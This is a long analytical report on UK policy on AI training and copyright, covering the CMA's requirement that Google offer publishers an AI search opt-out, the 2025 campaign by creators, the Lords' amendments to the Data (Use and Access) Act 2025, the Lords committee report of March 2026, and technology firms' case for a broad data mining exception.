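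On the day of the decision, Google began testing a setting in Search Console, its tool for website owners, that lets sites opt out of its AI search features. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* that sites that use the setting remain eligible for traditional results. According to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), the test started with some UK site owners, and sites that opt out get no visits from the AI features. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026) in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*.

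Some publishers may still feel unable to use the switch because AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page, as several respondents told the CMA before it decided. Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers that opt out of AI Overviews from its pilot AI deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). If that is true, a publisher would have to weigh the control it gains against the income it might lose, even though the CMA meant the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position in these negotiations.

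Under the CMA's timetable, most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to add the controls for single pages. No figures on how many publishers have opted out appear to be public yet. The CMA has said it will bring forward work on further measures, if needed, to secure a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers.

### Many opt-outs or few

In its March report, the UK government examined the dilemma that Ilott had described to the Lords committee. If many right holders opted out, developers could not gather enough material under the exception and would need licences for the rest, much as they do now. If few opted out, the result would resemble option 2, and right holders trying to sell licences would be "competing with free". The government could not say which outcome was more likely.

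A supporter of option 3 could answer that the outcome could fall between these extremes. The works whose owners opt out would tend to be the valuable ones, such as news, music and stock photographs, and developers would license them. Developers could use everything else without a licence, including forum posts, old product manuals and abandoned blogs, and few people would mind. Reddit gives this argument some support, because it stopped letting crawlers scrape its discussions without authorisation and then struck major licensing deals with Google and OpenAI.

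But Reddit owns the site that hosts its content and has the means to pursue developers that take it without a deal. An owner's ability to opt out depends more on its resources than on the value of its work. On present evidence, the most likely result is a mixture of the government's two outcomes. News publishers and record labels would opt out almost at once, and developers would lose much of the material they most wanted. Freelance photographers and small presses would only partly manage to opt out, and would lose control of works they had never agreed to share. Start-ups might also do badly, since the Startup Coalition expected small developers to find it harder than large ones to comply with opt-out standards.

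A photographer who reserved her rights under British law would also have gained no new protection against a company training its model in California, however good the opt-out technology was.

### What would show that an opt-out works

To test whether right holders can opt out in practice, researchers could ask a sample of them, including freelancers, whether they want to keep their work out of training, and then find out how many of those who do have managed it. They could also search the datasets developers use for other copies of the same works, though for private datasets this would require much more disclosure than most developers now offer. Counting the sites that block AI crawlers would not settle the question, because the count includes owners whose hosting company made the choice for them and leaves out people who wanted to opt out but did not know how.

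Compliance is easier to measure. Anyone can set up web pages that carry a clear rights reservation and have no other visitors, then check the server logs to see which crawlers come anyway. This would miss some crawlers that disguise themselves, so it would give a minimum rate of non-compliance.

The evidence also has to cover developers. If a British start-up can fine-tune a useful model on the material left after opt-outs, and the owners who opted out are selling licences, the exception is working as ministers wanted in 2024. If the start-up still has to license nearly everything, the exception has done little more than add a compliance burden.

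The Google requirement should provide some of this information. Google has to give the CMA data on publishers' use of each control every six months in the first year, and the regulator plans to examine how adoption differs between types of publisher and what stops some from opting out. It will also monitor whether Google makes more deals to pay for content. If small publishers use the switch about as readily as national newspapers and keep their ordinary search traffic, the claim that only large organisations can opt out will look weaker.

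## The creative industries' case for licensing every use

Most of the creative industries object to having to opt out at all, so they would have rejected even an opt-out that worked perfectly. UK Music, which represents the music business, told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Right holders argue that a developer who trains a commercial model on copyright works in the UK already needs a licence. They want the government to enforce that rule and see no need for a new exception.

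The British Copyright Council's *AI and Copyright Consultation 2024* supported none of the four options as drafted. The council, which responded on behalf of bodies representing over 500,000 creators and performers, came closest to backing option 1, licensing in all cases. It wanted to keep the existing law and require AI developers to record and disclose the works they scrape, with penalties for those who don't. It complained that ministers had tied disclosure rules to the opt-out exception when they could introduce them separately.

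The council is largely right about the law on commercial training in the UK. It also wanted every AI service on the UK market to comply with UK copyright law, so that developers that train abroad would be covered. The government declined to require this in March 2026.

### Consent, and the reply that models only learn

AI companies pay for chips and engineers, and right holders ask why training material should be free. In a 2023 survey of 1,000 artists by DACS, which manages copyright for visual artists, 95% said that training required consent, but 84% said they would sign up to a scheme that paid them when AI used their work. DACS has an interest in such schemes, and the survey did not measure the wider public's views.

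However, UK copyright law already allows some quotation, news reporting, teaching and library copying without permission, and the British Copyright Council accepts the exception for non-commercial research. Right holders therefore have to explain why AI training should not have an exception too.

Supporters of an exception say a model learns patterns, which nobody owns. Senftleben (2022), in *Compliance of National TDM Rules with International Copyright Law*, described data mining as an analytical use that leaves the "expressive core" of a work untouched.

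The argument that AI developers only want the facts in the works they copy is a reason to change UK law, not a defence under it, because the law restricts the copying itself. The argument is quite good for software that screens scans for cancer or detects harmful posts, but less convincing for a model that writes concert reviews. Developers pay for well-edited text partly because its writing quality makes it useful, so it is hard to argue that they only want the facts.

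### Competition from the outputs

Creators also object that their work helps build products that compete with them. Writing about music in August 2026, Baroness Keeley, the Lords committee's chair, said that AI-generated material was replacing human work and undercutting paid commissions. Some evidence of this comes from the freelance market, where researchers writing in Harvard Business Review in 2024 found that advertised writing jobs fell by 30% after the launch of ChatGPT, and image-creation jobs by 17% after the launch of AI image generators.

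But copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such, and the same commissions could be lost to a fully licensed model. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator is no better off if the developer bought its training pictures from a stock library. Licensing would benefit her by giving her the right to refuse, and perhaps a payment if the developer wanted her pictures in particular, but it would not protect her job.

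Several technology groups reply that refusal achieves little because training will happen abroad anyway. The Startup Coalition told the consultation that developers would train on British material whether or not its owners opted out, and that the UK would only lose "the economic upside". This is a serious objection to relying on UK law alone, but it also weakens the case for an exception, because developers who can train abroad anyway would have little reason to move to the UK. The British Copyright Council added that American developers had been scraping British work for more than five years without any visible boom in the UK.

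### Small creators and an unsettled market

Opting out would be hardest for individuals, and there is a little evidence of how many would manage it. In one of the few AI training schemes with published opt-out figures, fewer than 10% of eligible musicians opted out. Campaigners compare this with the surveys in which about nine in ten creators object to unlicensed training, and conclude that people do not know about opt-outs or cannot use them. That may be part of the explanation, but the scheme offers payment, so musicians may also be content to stay in.

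The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few existing licensing deals benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. For freelance illustrators, the main advantage of option 1 is probably the right to refuse use of their work. Most of the income would go to owners of large catalogues, at least until collective licensing develops.

The harm that talk of an exception does to licensing depends partly on the size of the market. The British Copyright Council cited a 2021 Publishers Association survey that valued commercial data mining licences at £335 million to UK publishers. The Council thought the market had since passed £1 billion, but admitted it had no accurate modelling. Both figures cover data mining in general, so they are of little use for estimating the market for generative AI licences. TechUK's smaller members said they had trouble getting data at scale under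 the present law.

### The three-step test

Right holders also have a legal argument, based on the treaty conditions that counted against option 2, the broad exception, in 2024. These conditions, known as the three-step test, first appeared in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and also bind members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). An exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council said that both option 2 and option 3, the exception with an opt-out, failed all three steps.

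Some scholars doubt that the test applies here. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026), an article in the journal IIC, argues that copies made for data mining fall outside the international right of reproduction, so the test matters only where national or regional law adopts it. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) takes the more usual view that data mining exceptions must pass the test like any others. The UK government has said that exceptions must comply with the test, so ministers would find it awkward to argue otherwise.

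On the first step, the council gave accessible copies for visually impaired people as a good example of a special case, because the use and the beneficiaries are both specific. Options 2 and 3 would have let anyone mine almost anything on the open web for any commercial purpose. The opt-out does not narrow those purposes, since it limits only which works a developer may use. The only WTO panel to interpret the test in a copyright dispute, in 2000, ruled against an American exemption for bars, restaurants and shops that played broadcast music, partly because it covered so many of them. The IIC article argues that AI training rules can pass the test and that a clear policy goal such as scientific research helps, which supports a narrow research exception better than it supports either option.

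The second step concerns how owners normally earn money from their works, and the council counted markets that might soon become important as well as existing ones. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* goes further, describing harm to the market for training licences, harm from outputs that closely copy a work, and harm from a mass of AI material that readers or listeners accept as a substitute. As an example of the last, it cites Amazon's limits on self-published books after a surge of AI-generated titles. The post argues that paying right holders cannot rescue an exception that fails this step.

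Counting lost training licences as harm is somewhat circular, because a developer needs such a licence only if the law requires one. However, owners were already selling these licences before the government proposed either option. Option 2 would have let developers stop paying for anything openly available. Ministers themselves said in 2024 that that option was "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

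Option 3 is much easier to defend on the second step, because an owner who wants to sell licences can opt out and sell them. According to the IIC article, this removes the conflict from the outset. Opting out works for a newspaper that controls its own website, but less well for a photographer whose pictures circulate on other people's sites. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the Berne Convention also forbids making copyright conditional on formalities, and a compulsory machine-readable notice amounts to one. If so, the EU's exception has the same defect.

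On the third step, the British Copyright Council called the loss of licensing income "by definition, unreasonable". This is too strong, because the test permits some prejudice, as the council conceded elsewhere in the same document. It made a better point that creators would have to accept uses that never name them. The IIC article suggests that paying right holders can make the prejudice reasonable where an exception covers commercial AI. Neither option included payment, although option 3 let owners refuse.

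Option 2 would probably fail the test, and option 3 would be open to challenge, mainly on the first step. But the test does not require a licence for every use. Even the Kluwer post, which is sympathetic to right holders, would let genuinely non-commercial research proceed freely and would allow much commercial training in return for a levy.

The council also threatened to challenge an exception in the courts. In 2015 the High Court had quashed a 2014 exception for private copying because the government lacked evidence to justify it. The council said that ministers again had too little evidence and seemed to have made up their minds when they endorsed option 3 in January 2025, during the consultation. But the precedent would apply only if ministers made the new exception by regulations, as they had the private copying exception, because courts cannot quash an Act of Parliament.

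### The campaign of 2025 and 2026

The campaign was most visible on 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, ran the slogan "Make It Fair" on newspaper front pages. Every national newspaper took part, according to *UK Government backs down on plan to weaken copyright* (Ponsford, 2026).

On the same day, more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of 12 recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Music Business Worldwide's *Damon Albarn, Kate Bush among 1,000+ artists to release silent album* reported that the track titles together spelled out a demand that the government not legalise "music theft". Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, had the idea. Annie Lennox, Hans Zimmer and Sam Fender took part, according to Hot Press' *Kate Bush and Annie Lennox among 1000 UK musicians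 on silent album* (2025), and the profits went to charity. Paul McCartney later contributed a bonus track, which LexisNexis described as two minutes and 45 seconds of an empty studio with a series of clicks.

Newton-Rex had also organised an open statement that called unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. By early 2025 it had more than 40,000 signatures. *Copyright and AI Training* (Stephens, 2026) lists Elton John, Dua Lipa, Kazuo Ishiguro and Tom Stoppard among the other well-known opponents of the government's plan.

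Unions and professional bodies focused on people with less fame and bargaining power. In January 2026 Equity, the Society of Authors and the associations of illustrators, musicians and photographers published *Brave New World?*, based on several years of surveys of their members and timed to precede the government's March report. The National Union of Journalists' London freelance branch met in Parliament on 8 June, after the government had dropped its preference for an opt-out exception. John McDonnell, the MP who hosted the meeting, told members that they were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026).

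Support from MPs was sometimes narrower than support from celebrities. A Commons motion against a broad exception, tabled a week before the March announcement, gathered 22 signatures, only two of them from the governing Labour Party (UK Parliament, 2026).

### How right holders received the decision

Most groups welcomed the March decision and immediately asked the government to go further. Owen Meredith, who runs the News Media Association, said he was pleased that the "unworkable" opt-out was no longer under consideration. Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, welcomed the "pause" and said that selling out the creative industries would have been "national self-sabotage", according to Screen Daily. "Pause" was more accurate than Meredith's description, since ministers had not ruled out the opt-out.

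Meredith said the possible exception for science and research could be "even more harmful" than the opt-out plan. Dan Conway, the chief executive of the Publishers Association, wanted ministers to rule out that exception and any other new ones, and to legislate for transparency, according to the International Publishers Association.

Academic publishers have reason to fear a narrow research exception more than a broad one, because it might come without an opt-out and researchers are their main customers. A drug company that now pays to mine journals might no longer need a separate licence to do so, although publishers could still charge for access to the journals. Songwriters and novelists have less to worry about, provided the exception excludes models that generate competing work, as the government suggested it could. The risk to news publishers is somewhere in between, and depends on how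 widely the law defines "commercial research".

According to Stephens, Newton-Rex was concerned that ministers talked about paying creators but said little about asking their permission. A compulsory licence with a fee would compensate creators without requiring their consent.

The requests have mostly stayed the same since Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. Keeley asked him to look at the solutions in her committee's March report, and pointed out that music exports earn the UK £4.8 billion a year. After the government replied in August to Edward Phelan's petition for a disclosure duty, the petition was still far short of the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

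Some groups now treat AI as one problem among several. The Association of Independent Music, which represents independent record labels, has asked the government to help investigate the economics of recording and releasing music. Music Week's *AIM CEO Gee Davy calls on government to back 'urgent investigation'* lists AI alongside the cost of exporting to the EU and the threat to recording studios.

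### How far the campaign explains the reversal

Ministers gave the campaign much of the credit. Kendall told Parliament that the government had listened, and the government's report listed the "strong views from the consultation" first among its reasons for dropping the preference. The campaign had helped to produce those views through thousands of template responses. Stephens, who supports the creators, called the campaign "very effective".

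The timing fits this account fairly well. In January 2025 ministers were still promoting option 3, but by May they were backing away from it. The research evidence had not changed much in that time, but the policy had become much more politically damaging. The campaign overlapped with a fight in the House of Lords over the same issue, though, so the effect of the newspapers and musicians is hard to separate from that of the peers.

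The front pages and the silent album may have mattered less than they seem to. The creative industries had forced the government to abandon its 2022 plan without either, so their ordinary lobbying may have been enough. Option 3 was also easy to give up, because several of the largest AI developers opposed it and ministers had no workable opt-out to offer. The government did not agree to requests from the creative industries that technology companies strongly resisted, such as a detailed disclosure duty or UK rules for models trained abroad.

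Option 3 already had weak evidence and little support, and the campaign probably made it impossible for ministers to keep defending it. Without the campaign, they might have kept it as their preference while they worked on the opt-out technology. The government's own reasons better explain why ministers chose nothing in its place, particularly the unsettled American law and the lack of evidence about what an exception would bring to the UK.

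## The House of Lords and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

While musicians and newspapers campaigned against the opt-out exception, the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, tried to use a government data bill to make AI developers disclose the works they train on. Its members, known as peers, gave up in June 2025, but by then ministers had agreed to publish a report and an economic impact assessment, which both appeared on 18 March 2026.

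The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in October 2024 with no provisions on copyright. The official notes to the finished law, *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), list its aims as economic growth, modern digital government and improving people's lives. The law covered matters such as digital identity services and a register of underground pipes and cables.

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, had tried to protect copyright before. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), part of the official record of debates, she proposed an amendment to a digital markets bill while Labour was in opposition. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, speaking for Labour in January 2024, said she hoped that bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". By 2025 Jones was a minister, and she resisted Kidron's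 amendments to the data bill.

The data bill was still in the Lords in December 2024, when the government opened its copyright consultation and announced that it preferred an opt-out. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, later told MPs that he regretted how the bill and the consultation had "collided". The bill also let ministers make businesses release data, with fines for those that refused. Kidron could therefore treat a list of training material as another kind of business data and rely on the bill's enforcement powers.

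### How the amendments shrank

Kidron's first package of amendments was the widest. As Kidron explained in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, it would have kept the existing law, under which AI firms must seek a licence, and made every web scraper and general-purpose AI model with a link to the UK comply with it. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, would have had enforcement duties. Peers backed the first of these amendments on 28 January 2025, and the rest went into the bill with it. The government then used its majority in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, to remove the amendments, and added its own clauses promising an economic assessment and a report within 12 months.

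In May Kidron came back with Amendment 49B, which dealt only with disclosure. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), ministers would have had to put draft regulations before Parliament within 12 months of the bill becoming law. The regulations would have covered any AI service with a significant number of UK users, or one aimed at them, wherever the developer had trained the model. Developers would have had to:

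- publish information about the text and data used in training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation;
- give copyright owners an effective way to identify every individual work of theirs that the developer had used;
- name their crawlers, the company responsible for each one, and its purpose.

Ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies, but they would have had to provide for enforcement, including fines.

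A week later, Amendment 49D kept the test of UK users but dropped most of the detail. Developers would have had to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works the developers had used and how they had obtained them. The amendment removed the duties on crawlers and made enforcement optional. Kidron also moved the deadline to six months after the government's report, so that ministers could finish their work before drafting any rules.

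Amendment 49F, in June, would have placed duties on the Technology Secretary but none on developers. According to the UK Parliament record, he would have had to tell the Commons, within three months of the report, how much copyright infringement he thought was taking place. He would also have had to bring forward a draft bill on transparency. Kidron called this a "just in case" amendment and said ministers should have accepted 49D.

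The Commons rejected 49F the next day, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025), a page on a website that tracks MPs' votes. The main votes up to that point were:

| Date in 2025 | House | Decision | Count | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Backed the first amendment in Kidron's package | 145–126 | UK Parliament |
| 12 May | Lords | Backed 49B | 272–125 | UK Parliament |
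| 14 May | Commons | Rejected 49B | 297–168 | Beyond the Vote |
| 19 May | Lords | Backed 49D | 289–118 | UK Parliament |
| 22 May | Commons | Rejected 49D | 195–124 | Beyond the Vote |
| 2 June | Lords | Backed 49F | 242–116 | UK Parliament |
| 3 June | Commons | Rejected 49F | 317–185 | Beyond the Vote |

### Ping-pong and financial privilege

Both Houses must agree on the same text before a bill can become law. Towards the end, the bill passes back and forth between them, a stage known as ping-pong. When one House rejects an amendment, it gives a reason, and the other can accept the rejection, insist on the amendment, or propose an alternative. Until June, Kidron responded to each rejection by proposing an alternative.

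The Commons rejected 49B citing financial privilege, its long-standing claim to control taxation and public spending. If a Lords amendment would cost public money, MPs can reject it on this basis without answering the arguments in its favour, and by convention the Lords do not insist on it. Nusrat Ghani, a deputy speaker, told MPs on 14 May that 49B engaged financial privilege, according to Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025). Jones later indicated that enforcement was the difficulty, presumably because a regulator would need funding.

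Kidron's amendment 49D made enforcement optional, but the Chair ruled that it, too, engaged privilege. One MP said it was "very unclear" how, since the amendment did not require any spending. He pointed to the word "may", but that applied only to enforcement, and ministers would still have had to make the regulations.

The Commons could have accepted either amendment despite its privilege. Each time, the Chair said that if MPs agreed to the amendment, she would record that the House had waived its privilege. Although the Chair ruled on privilege, the government decided to oppose the amendments.

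### The ministers' case and the peers' case

Ministers first argued that this was the wrong bill, with Chris Bryant, a minister in both the technology and culture departments, telling MPs in March that a "data measure" was not the right vehicle. Kidron replied that the parliamentary clerks had no problem with her amendments. Bryant's objection was less persuasive because the government had no other bill ready, and Kyle would not tell MPs when one might come.

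Ministers also said that Parliament should not decide the matter while they were still analysing the consultation. Jones asked what peers would say to the 11,500 people who had responded if the answer was already in statute. This was a fair objection to 49B, but a much weaker one to 49D, which would have left the design of the rules until after the government's report. 49D would have committed ministers in advance only to some kind of disclosure duty, and Kyle himself told MPs that transparency was "essential".

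Kyle made the better argument, which was that one law, written with both industries, should cover transparency, licensing and technical standards together. With disclosure alone, a novelist might learn that an American company had used her books but still have no claim against it in a British court. AI founders, investors and some academics also warned in an open letter that the amendments were "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI".

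The government's objections to the drafting were hard to satisfy. Kidron complained that ministers had rejected one version as too comprehensive and the next as not comprehensive enough. Hansard records Kyle telling MPs on 22 May that 49D "does not include powers of enforcement", but the clause allowed the regulations to provide for enforcement. Kidron had left out the details after the first ruling on privilege.

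The peers mainly argued that delay was harming copyright owners. They thought the existing law was clear enough, but said owners could not enforce it without knowing who had copied their work. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, asked how anyone could go to court over copying they could not see, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Another peer, who earns royalties himself, said reassurances "do not, sadly, pay the rent". Kidron said royalties took the place of sick pay, holiday pay and pensions for many freelancers.

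Kyle conceded that AI models had already absorbed much creative work, although he said this had usually happened abroad. That weakens the claim that the amendments would have stopped what Kidron called "stealing", because UK copyright law does not cover copies made in other countries. Disclosure would still have helped copyright owners find out about copying and negotiate over it.

The peers were right to doubt that reports would lead to protection. Kyle told MPs in May 2025 that he would propose legislation "as soon as I can". A year later, after he had left his post, the government had no current plans to amend copyright law. If Amendment 49D had become law, publishing the report in March 2026 would have obliged ministers to produce draft disclosure rules by 18 September.

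The dispute did change what ministers said about option 3, the exception with an opt-out. When an MP asked Kyle on 22 May whether he had abandoned it, he replied that he had once thought it could bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case". Another MP suggested that Kyle might have been less conciliatory without the Lords' persistence, which seems likely.

### Why the Lords gave way

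On 2 June Jones offered three concessions. The government's report would also cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of any rules. Ministers would publish it and the economic assessment within nine months instead of 12. If they had not finished after six months, they would give Parliament a progress report. Kidron said she had first heard of the concessions during the debate. She called them welcome but too small to "add up to a real change".

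Two days later Jones asked peers to accept government amendments in place of 49F. They insisted on 49F instead, which put the bill at risk. A bill falls if each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative, a situation known as double insistence. According to Hansard, Jones warned peers that it would be "unprecedented" to collapse a bill that did nothing to weaken copyright. On 10 June the Commons again refused 49F but offered changes of its own, so the bill survived.

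Peers were reluctant to go further. Many accept that an unelected chamber should eventually give way to an elected one. The Conservatives had supplied 156 of the 272 votes for 49B, and their front bench said on 2 June that it could not take part in "protracted ping-pong". Without them, Kidron had little chance of winning many more votes. Labour peers were unlikely to make up the difference, although the number voting with her rose from seven on 12 May to 18 a week later.

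The bill also mattered for reasons other than copyright. Ministers said the EU was waiting for it to pass before deciding whether personal data could continue to flow freely to the UK. It also contained new offences on intimate deepfakes and, to help bereaved parents, a way for coroners to have online data preserved after a death. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who voted for 49D, had said in May that the bill needed to become law quickly.

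Berkeley told the Lords on 11 June that neither he nor Kidron wanted to collapse the bill, according to Hansard. The Lords agreed to the bill that day, and it became law on 19 June 2025 without a disclosure duty.

### What sections 135, 136 and 137 require

The Act left the government with three duties concerning AI and copyright:

- Section 135: publish an assessment of the economic impact of each of the consultation's four options, including the effects on copyright owners, AI developers and users.
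- Section 136: publish a report on the use of copyright works to develop AI systems. It must cover technical ways to control that use, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement.
- Section 137: give Parliament a progress statement within six months, unless both documents had already appeared.

The nine-month deadline for the report ran from the day the Act passed, and the government published both documents on the last day allowed (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

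These duties explain why Kendall had to say something in March, but not why she dropped the opt-out. The Act requires ministers to assess four options and to address disclosure and enforcement, but it does not require them to choose an option or to legislate on disclosure or enforcement. In April 2026 a member of the Lords asked whether an assessment with no preferred option was enough to satisfy section 135. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said the section required an assessment of each option, which seems correct on the wording of the Act.

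### The Lords committee's report of March 2026

Twelve days before the government's deadline, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). The committee advised ministers to rule out a commercial data mining exception with an opt-out, which the consultation paper had favoured, and to take a "licensing-first" approach.

The committee's inquiry was short, with seven hearings, 21 witnesses and 29 written submissions. Ten of its 13 members, including the chair, Baroness Keeley, had already supported Amendment 49D, and only Lord Tarassenko had voted against it. The committee's conclusions may still be right, but they are not an independent check on the arguments made in 2025.

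The committee concluded that copying works for training may count in law as reproduction, and rejected the comparison with human learning. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, had told it that unlicensed copying for training was "capable of constituting infringement", and that the scale of training set it apart from human learning. But he also supported some form of commercial exception, so his evidence supports the committee's reading of the current law better than its view that the law should stay as it is.

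The committee also argued that technology companies would not be asking for a new exception if they thought the existing ones clearly covered training. This is reasonable, but a company that expects to win in court may still prefer a clear statute to years of litigation.

Some of its evidence was about the harm caused by delay. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' copyright body, said that when it offered licences to companies that make image generators, many replied that they would wait for the result of the government's consultation. DACS would earn money from those licences, but Selhi's account is still more direct evidence than both industries' general complaints about uncertainty.

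The committee also heard new evidence on opt-outs. Cloudflare, the network services company, reported that about 8% of publishers fully blocked Google's crawler, while 78% blocked ChatGPT's and 80% blocked Anthropic's. Google used the same crawler for its search engine, so the figures suggest that publishers opt out readily when doing so doesn't put their search visibility at risk. OpenAI, which wanted a broad exception, said that the EU's opt-out system faced "significant implementation challenges". The committee also cited studies suggesting that most AI crawlers run by large companies obey robots.txt, which is more favourable to developers than right holders' complaints imply.

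The committee was not convinced that copyright was the main obstacle to AI investment. It compared the £124 billion that the creative industries contributed to the economy in 2023 with about £12 billion from the AI sector in 2024. Those figures show how much the UK could lose if an exception seriously damaged the creative industries, but they do not help estimate how much damage it would do.

Besides ruling out the opt-out exception, the committee asked the government to:

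- publish a final decision on AI and copyright within 12 months;
- state publicly, in the meantime, that commercial developers operating in the UK should obtain licences for training;
- make large developers disclose information about their training data by law, with a regulator to enforce the duty;
- protect creators and performers from unauthorised digital replicas and from AI outputs "in the style of" their work.

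It also opposed a narrower proposal from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, to extend the non-commercial research exception to all research and development before a product reaches the market. The News Media Association had told the committee that this would weaken right holders when they had the most bargaining power.

In her statement to the UK Parliament on 18 March, Kendall said the committee had recognised that "it will take time to get this right". The committee did say that the government was right to gather evidence before deciding, but it also said that uncertainty had stalled licensing and investment, and that no solution would satisfy everyone.

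The government replied formally on 15 May. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, ministers answered each recommendation largely by repeating what they had said in March. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Keeley said she was pleased that the government no longer preferred an opt-out. But her committee had asked ministers to rule it out. The technology industry was dissatisfied for the opposite reason. techUK (2026) had already disagreed with the committee's recommendations and wanted more clarity on how to encourage data mining.

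The committee's 12 months run out in March 2027.

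## The case for a wider exception: technology companies, start-ups and researchers

Technology companies and researchers both wanted wider exceptions to copyright, but they wanted different ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, wanted option 2, a broad exception with no opt-out. It would have let a company copy any work it could lawfully access, for any purpose, including training a chatbot or a music generator. Life sciences firms, libraries and some academics wanted a focused exception for research or analysis, which would leave songwriters and novelists with most of the control they have now. In March 2026 the government set option 2 aside but left open the possibility of a focused exception.

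Option 2 and a narrower exception for research are easy to confuse because the same examples support both. OpenAI defended option 2 partly by pointing to medical research and climate modelling, which a narrower exception could cover without allowing chatbot training. Some research groups also preferred option 2, including EARE (2025), an alliance of research and innovation bodies, and BILETA, an association of academics who work on law and technology.

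### Legal certainty and parity with other countries

The fullest public case for option 2 is OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). OpenAI said companies build data centres where the law clearly supports their work, because the centres tie up money and staff for years. It said it could invest in the United States, where it had just announced the $500 billion Stargate project, because American law has exceptions such as fair use. It also argued that the UK would need to offer better rules than the EU, because the EU has a larger market.

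The American example doesn't support the point about legal certainty very well, because courts there decide fair use case by case. By March 2026 there were more than 70 American copyright cases over AI, according to the UK government, most involving fair use. Dozens were already under way in May 2025. OpenAI and its competitors have invested heavily in the United States anyway, so legal certainty can't be a strict condition of investment.

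Right holders also deny that UK law is uncertain, and the British Copyright Council rejected the government's claim that the current regime is ambiguous. If commercial training in the UK already needs a licence, much of what OpenAI calls certainty would be permission to train without one. The law is unclear in some cases, such as when a university trains a model for research and a company later sells it, but ministers could clarify these without adopting option 2.

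Supporters of option 2 also wanted the UK to match competing countries. OpenUK (2025), which represents the open-source technology community, cited American fair use and Singapore's data mining exception. It complained that the Hargreaves Review, an independent review of intellectual property, had already called for more certainty in 2011. BSA (2025), a software industry body, also backed option 2. The Startup Coalition told the government that no other option would bring the UK closer to other countries "going for gold in the AI race".

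However, those countries have different rules. Japan's exception does not apply if a use unreasonably harms the copyright owner, and US fair use depends partly on the effect on the market for the work. The UK government modelled option 2 on Singapore's law because that law has no such general fairness test. Depending on how the American cases end, option 2 could have been more permissive than US law. Some right holders told the government they would prefer fair use to an EU-style opt-out, because they expected courts to interpret fair use narrowly.

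OpenAI did not ask for an exception with no limits. It proposed that developers should:

- use only copies they had obtained lawfully;
- not distribute the training copies or use them for anything else;
- take reasonable steps to stop their models producing infringing outputs.

It also suggested a separate law against unauthorised AI imitations of artists' voices and appearance. In general, it argued that the law should restrict a model's outputs rather than its training data, because limits on training affect every later use, including harmless ones.

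These conditions would give creators less than they might seem to. Anything on an open website is lawfully available for free, so the first condition mostly protects work behind a paywall. The third would help a novelist whose sentences reappear in a chatbot's answer, but not an illustrator who loses commissions to original images from a model trained on her work. OpenAI pointed out that Japan's music and animation industries had kept growing since the country's exception took effect in 2019. That suggests such an exception need not be ruinous, but it does not show how fast those industries would have grown without it.

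### Whether option 2 would help small firms

The Startup Coalition argued that every other option would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants" over start-ups, which are less able to train abroad. The UK government accepted much of this argument in March, writing that small and micro firms might be more likely than large ones to rely on a British exception.

OpenAI added that compulsory licensing would favour the richest technology companies, which already hold a lot of data and can afford to buy more. Some also own games and television programmes, which they could use without paying and refuse to license to competitors. This concern about competition is reasonable, but OpenAI listed itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" at risk in the same document that mentions its $500 billion project.

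But option 2 would help many start-ups less than its supporters imply, because the specialist material they need for fine-tuning is often not on the open web. A copyright exception lets a firm copy only material it can already access. A legal start-up that wanted a publisher's annotated case reports would still have to buy access, and the publisher could raise the price to reflect data mining. Developers that need huge numbers of ordinary web pages would benefit most clearly, and most of them train their models abroad.

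### Why some developers found option 3 too restrictive

OpenAI had two main objections to option 3, the exception with an opt-out. First, an easy opt-out would leave too little material to train on, so only the wealthiest companies could license enough for an advanced model. Second, developers would have to disclose sensitive details of their training, which OpenAI thought would mainly strengthen copyright owners' bargaining position. It expected the result to resemble the present law with extra compliance costs.

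The other complaint was that opt-outs did not work well in the EU, where nobody had settled which methods were valid. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, called option 3 the "most problematic" of the four options because it would not provide legal certainty. BILETA warned of "opt-out shopping", in which a developer finds the same work on several websites and relies on the copy without a rights reservation.

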